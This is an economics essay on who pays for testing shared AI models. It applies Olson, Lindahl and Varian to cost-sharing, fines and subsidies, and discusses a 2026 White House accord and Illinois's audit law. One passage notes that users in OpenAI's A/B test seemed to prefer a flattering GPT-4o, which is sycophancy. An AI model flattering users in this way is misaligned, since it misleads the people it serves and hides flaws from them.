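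When small users join, a developer buys more hours because every new customer adds to its sales, while a dominant user buys no more. With 960 small users, a developer with an α of 0.4 would buy 2,996 hours, and the waste would stay at $58,400 instead of rising to $2.08 million. The objection is correct on this point, and Olson's claim that larger groups fall further short does not apply to developers.

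But α also varies from flaw to flaw. It is high for mistakes that customers notice, such as code that doesn't run, and low for mistakes they can't see, such as a slightly wrong dose. For some flaws it can be negative for a while. Users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the flattering GPT-4o, so sales alone gave the company no reason to look for the problem. A developer also gains from fixing a flaw but usually loses from making it public. A large customer has no such conflict unless it competes with the other users.

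Small users help pay for the developer's checks, since the price of the model covers some of its testing. "Exploitation of the great by the small" therefore fits the checking done after the developer stops, not the relationship between small users and the developer. With an α of 0.17, a customer with 10 per cent of the total stake would not add an hour of checking, and only someone who counts other people's losses would. This agrees with the mapping's finding that much of the money for outside evaluation comes from governments and charities.

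Developers don't leave all the checking to governments, although by Varian's reasoning a developer that moves first could do so if a government values the checks more. Government testers have too little time and access to take over, and an untested model would be hard to sell.

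## Sharing the cost of the extra checking

The dominant user stops checking 458 hours short of the social optimum, and the sixty-one users together would gain about $58,400 from those hours. One remedy is for the users to share the cost of those hours. Olson showed that a group of volunteers reaches its optimum only if its members divide the marginal cost in the same proportion as the additional benefits.

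### Why every other split stops short

Suppose a user has a fraction s of the total stake and pays a fraction p of the price of every hour. On the exponential curve, the number of hours it wants is

$$Q^{*}+\frac{\ln(s/p)}{k},$$

where Q* is the optimum of 2,303 hours and k is 0.002. If p equals s, the logarithm is zero and the user wants exactly the optimum. If p is larger than s, it wants less.

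The dominant user has 40 per cent of the stake, so it would be overcharged if it paid half the cost of every hour and the sixty small users paid the other half. It would want 2,191 hours of checking, and the small users would want 2,394. Checking would stop at 2,191 hours, because the small users would have to pay the full $200 for the next hour, which is worth only $150 to them combined.

Olson explains why a wrong split of the cost can't lead to too much checking when members are free to stop paying. The fractions of the cost add up to one, and so do the fractions of the benefit. If one member's fraction of the cost is smaller than its fraction of the benefit, another member's must be larger, and that overcharged member stops paying first.

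Olson's example is a farm whose landlord and tenant share the crop. The tenant often pays for all the labour and fertiliser, so he stops adding them when his share of the extra crop no longer covers their cost, and the farm grows less than it could. To avoid this, the two would have to share the cost of fertiliser in the same proportion as the crop.

In 1919, the economist Erik Lindahl proposed a price system that satisfies Olson's condition. Each member pays a price per unit equal to its own marginal benefit at the optimum. In the example, the dominant user's Lindahl price is $80 an hour and each of the sixty small users' is $2, which adds up to $200. At these prices, all the users want the same 2,303 hours.

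### Two ways to divide the bill

Olson's condition applies to additional hours, so it doesn't determine who pays for the hours the dominant user would have bought anyway. The table adds what each side pays for checking to what it still expects to lose.

| Arrangement | Dominant user | Sixty small users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement (1,844 hours) | $468,900 | $150,000 | $618,900 |
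| All 2,303 hours split by stake | $224,200 | $336,300 | $560,500 |
| Only the extra 458 hours split by stake | $445,500 | $115,000 | $560,500 |

Both agreements give the group the same amount of checking and the same total gain. But if the users split the cost of all 2,303 hours in proportion to their stakes, the small users pay $276,300 and still expect to lose $60,000. Together, these amounts are more than twice what they expect to lose when they pay nothing, so they refuse.

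The extra 458 hours cost $91,600. If the users split only that sum in proportion to their stakes, the small users pay about $55,000 and their expected loss falls by $90,000, so they gain about $35,000. The dominant user gains about $23,000.

Even this agreement is hard to keep. Each small user pays $916 and gains $1,500 in protection. If one of them refuses while the others go on paying their $2 an hour, the dominant user must pay $82 for each extra hour and stops about 12 hours sooner. The refuser saves $916, and its expected losses rise by only about $25. All sixty small users have this same incentive to refuse. They could agree to pay only if everybody signs, but the other fifty-nine would still want a deal after one refusal, so the condition may not be believable. The developer could instead add the $916 to each customer's bill, since it already knows who they are and collects money from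 them.

### When Lindahl prices leave some members worse off

Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004), in *Lindahl vs. Cournot Nash*, studied when a whole group gains by moving from separate choices to Lindahl prices. They divide the move into an increase in the amount of the good, which helps everyone, and a change in the members' shares of the cost, which helps some and hurts others. A contributor whose share stays the same or falls always gains, but a member whose share rises may gain or lose.

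In their example, each of two countries has a satisfaction equal to its private spending times the collective good, as the three users with different incomes did. If their total income is $9 million and both contribute, each reaches a satisfaction of 9 when they choose separately, regardless of how the income is divided between them. Under Lindahl prices, a country's satisfaction is 9/4 times its income in millions. The poorer country therefore gains only if its income is above $4 million. Otherwise, it prefers to keep paying less than its share.

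The same thing happens with the three users with incomes of $1 million, $2 million and $3 million. Under Lindahl prices, the poorest user's satisfaction falls from 1.67 to 1.5, because that user had been getting its checking for free. The middle user's satisfaction rises from 2.78 to 3, even though its share of the cost rises from a fifth to a third, and the richest user gains the most.

Larger groups make Lindahl prices easier to accept, because checking falls further short of the efficient level when more users choose separately. With two users at each of the three incomes, everyone gains. Buchholz and colleagues prove that, with these tastes, combining three copies of any group is always enough for everyone to gain. But they prove that some income distributions are so unequal that only one member gains.

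Income effects are weak for firms, but inequality matters for them in the same way. With $10 million at stake, the small users would accept a full split by stake if the largest user held less than about 18 per cent of it. They refuse in the main example because a user with 40 per cent already does so much checking that benefits them. If the largest user held 10 per cent, roughly the upper limit for Anthropic's biggest customer in 2026, a full split would take the other users from $900,000 of expected loss to about $504,000 of cost and loss combined. So Lindahl prices may suit a real model's customers better than the sixty-one users in the example.

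### Whether anyone can fix the baseline

Splitting the cost of only the extra hours requires a baseline, the number of hours the dominant user would have bought without an agreement. Only the dominant user knows this number, and it gains by understating it.

Suppose the dominant user claims to have $2 million at stake instead of $4 million. It would then seem to want 1,498 hours on its own, and the group's optimum would seem to be 2,191. The dominant user pays for the first 1,498 hours and a quarter of the other 693. Its cost and remaining loss come to about $384,000, which is $61,000 less than if it had told the truth. The small users' cost and remaining loss come to about $179,000, compared with $150,000 without any agreement. They sign because they believe they would otherwise have an expected loss of $300,000.

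The lie mostly moves the bill to the small users and leaves the group as a whole only about $2,700 short of its best result. But if the small users suspect a lie, they may refuse an honest offer too, and then the group loses the whole $58,400.

The dominant user can prepare for a baseline of last year's hours by buying fewer hours beforehand, although this baseline looks safer because the developer or an auditor could verify it. If the dominant user bought 1,500 hours instead of 1,844 for one version of the model, it would be about $30,000 worse off. The small users would then cover 60 per cent of another 344 hours for each later version, so the dominant user would pay about $41,000 less each time and recover its loss with the first.

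The developer could estimate each customer's stake from its bill, which the customer can't easily understate, and calculate the baseline from those estimates. A customer can still argue that its bill overstates its stake, and sometimes it will be right, as with a retailer that uses a model heavily for tidying slides. But a rough baseline that is hard to manipulate is probably better than an accurate one that depends on the dominant user's honesty.

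### Letting users set each other's subsidies

Varian designed a game in which the users reveal the right prices themselves. Two users first name, at the same time, the rate at which each will subsidise the other's contributions, and then choose their own contributions. When there are no income effects, the only stable outcome is the one with Lindahl prices.

In the example, suppose an association acts for all sixty small users, so that the two players are the association and the dominant user. Let a be the share that the association pays of any hour the dominant user buys, and b the share that the dominant user pays of any hour the association buys. The dominant user then pays 1 − a of the price of an hour it buys and b of the price of an hour the association buys. If b is less than 1 − a, the dominant user does better by raising its subsidy a little, so that the association buys the hours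 instead. If b is greater than 1 − a, it does better by cutting its subsidy and buying the hours itself. The association reasons in the same way, so the two settle only where a and b add up to one.

Each side then buys until its own marginal benefit equals the price it pays after the subsidy. Both conditions hold only when a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. The dominant user then pays $80 for each hour and the association pays $120, regardless of which of them buys it. Together they buy 2,303 hours.

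A group of free-riders can lose by getting organised, and the sixty small users would be better off staying out of the subsidy game. Once they unite, their association has $6 million at stake and becomes the largest user. Without subsidies, it would buy 2,047 hours for everybody, and its cost and remaining loss would total about $509,000. The subsidy game lowers that total to $336,300, but the sixty users bear only $150,000 if they stay divided.

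Varian extended the game to more than two users by having each user set the subsidies that others pay to a third, so that no user sets its own price. Whoever runs the game does not need to know any user's stake, but the users need to know one another's, and few customers of an AI developer do.

### Fining the cheapest checker

Varian also considered penalties. He found that when users' checking hours add together and one user can check more cheaply than the rest, a court should fine that user an amount equal to the other users' losses each time the system fails. That user then bears everyone's losses, so it buys the socially optimal amount of checking. The court needs no baseline, but it has to know which user can check most cheaply.

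For a shared AI model, that is probably the developer. Suppose it can check for $100 an hour and already loses 17 cents in sales for every dollar its users lose, as in the earlier illustration. It stops after about 1,763 hours, leaving users with an expected loss of $294,000. If it also had to pay the other 83 cents as a fine, it would check for about 2,649 hours and reduce the expected loss to $50,000, which is the best result at that price.

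Fining the dominant user instead would be much less sensible. If nobody could check for less than $200 an hour, that user would buy the optimal 2,303 hours but, with the fines, would end up about $91,600 worse off than before, and it could leave for another model.

Courts could give the money to the users who were harmed. In Varian's model, those users would then stop checking, which does no damage because only the user who can check at the lowest cost should be checking. He warns that this result is delicate. Large payments might lead some users to try to get harmed, and he expects each failure to produce many plaintiffs, each wanting as much money as possible. A solicitor who expects compensation for every invented citation has less reason to look up the cases.

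Fines work badly when everyone has to be careful, as with the secret test that all sixty-one users hold. In such cases Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it pay. The right standard in the example is about 247 hours per user. Meeting it would cost a small user about $49,400 for protection worth about $39,000 to that user, so the rule helps the group mainly at the small users' expense.

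A fine can also cover only losses that someone notices and traces to the model, so it does little about hidden flaws such as a slightly wrong dose.

### Who pays for the next hour of state testing

Taxpayers fund the government institutes that test AI models, so one country pays the full cost of each hour of testing, even though it helps users everywhere. A government that counted only its own citizens' losses, and whose citizens held 40 per cent of the world's stake, would stop testing at the same point as the dominant user.

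Within a country, what people pay in taxes doesn't closely match what they have at stake either. Olson suggests in a footnote that a government will tend to spend too little on something if it taxes more people than the spending benefits. Taxpayers who never use a model and don't expect it to harm them have little reason to support more testing.

The effect of public money also depends on what it buys. An institute that repeated the dominant user's tests would only crowd them out. If the state instead paid $120 towards each hour after the 1,844th, it would bring total checking to the optimum for about $55,000. The state would have the same trouble with the baseline as the small users would.

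This problem doesn't arise when the institute tests for flaws that the dominant user never meets, because nobody is checking for those anyway. Companies have offered to do some of this testing themselves. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, several pledged at the 2026 AI Impact Summit in India to improve their tests across languages and contexts. But each company still pays for every further test, and the benefit goes largely to users who may bring it little revenue.

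### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary, one-page document, which the president called "self-policing". Each company promises internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this.

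The wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits the companies to working with an outside auditor but does not mention who pays. Presumably each developer hires its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A developer can therefore decide how many hours the auditor works, and the developer has the same reason as before to stop early.

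If checking costs $200 an hour and a developer bears 17 per cent of users' losses, it wants 1,417 hours of checking in total, and the auditor's hours may replace some of its own. The accord adds to the total only if the auditor checks things the developer would have skipped, or if publicity about the audit makes customers react more strongly to flaws.

The companies also agreed to meet and set standards. If they built tests together and split the cost of each new test according to what each company gained from it, they would satisfy Olson's condition among themselves. The quoted text contains no such formula, though it does say that turning the steps into law "may make sense" as the technology develops.

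### Illinois's audits from 2028

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York's law on advanced models does so. The requirement covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The first audits are due from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

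The developer hires and pays the auditor. The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. Those clauses don't stop a developer from choosing a different auditor the following year.

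The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls are adequate, which is different from searching the model for flaws. The developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, including through outside testers, and the auditor can report violations of it. But the developer writes the framework, so it still has a lot of influence over how many hours of testing it must buy. A broad framework also creates more ways to fail an audit. Cooley warns that audit reports may become evidence in lawsuits and guide regulators to a company's weaknesses, which gives a developer another reason to promise little in its framework.

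The engrossed bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Invented citations and most wrong doses fall outside this definition. The bill's penalties also differ greatly from Varian's fine. They are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and they punish breaches such as a missing audit or report, regardless of how much users lost. For an incident that caused just over $1 billion in damage, a fine equal to the losses would be about a thousand times the maximum penalty for a first violation.

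Even so, a legal requirement can solve a problem that voluntary agreements can't. Suppose a hundred customers have $100,000 at stake each, so none would check alone, and a law makes their developer buy 2,303 hours of checking instead of 1,417. The extra hours cost about $177,000. If the developer passes this on to customers in proportion to their stakes, each pays about $1,770 and its expected loss falls by about $4,880. This divides the cost much as Lindahl prices would, and no customer can refuse to pay without giving up the model. But the law has to set the number of hours, which Illinois's audit requirement doesn't do.

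The bill comes closest to Olson's condition in its fees. Each large developer must pay its pro rata share of what it costs the state to administer the Act, including any deficit from earlier years, so every large developer pays part of the cost of any extra work the state agency does. The fees cover administration, but a legislature could use the same clause to pay for testers. It would need to specify how to calculate the shares, because the bill doesn't define "pro rata". Shares based on revenue would roughly follow the users' stakes, while equal shares would overcharge the smallest developer. Unlike Olson's volunteers, that developer could not stop paying, but it could lobby for a smaller agency.
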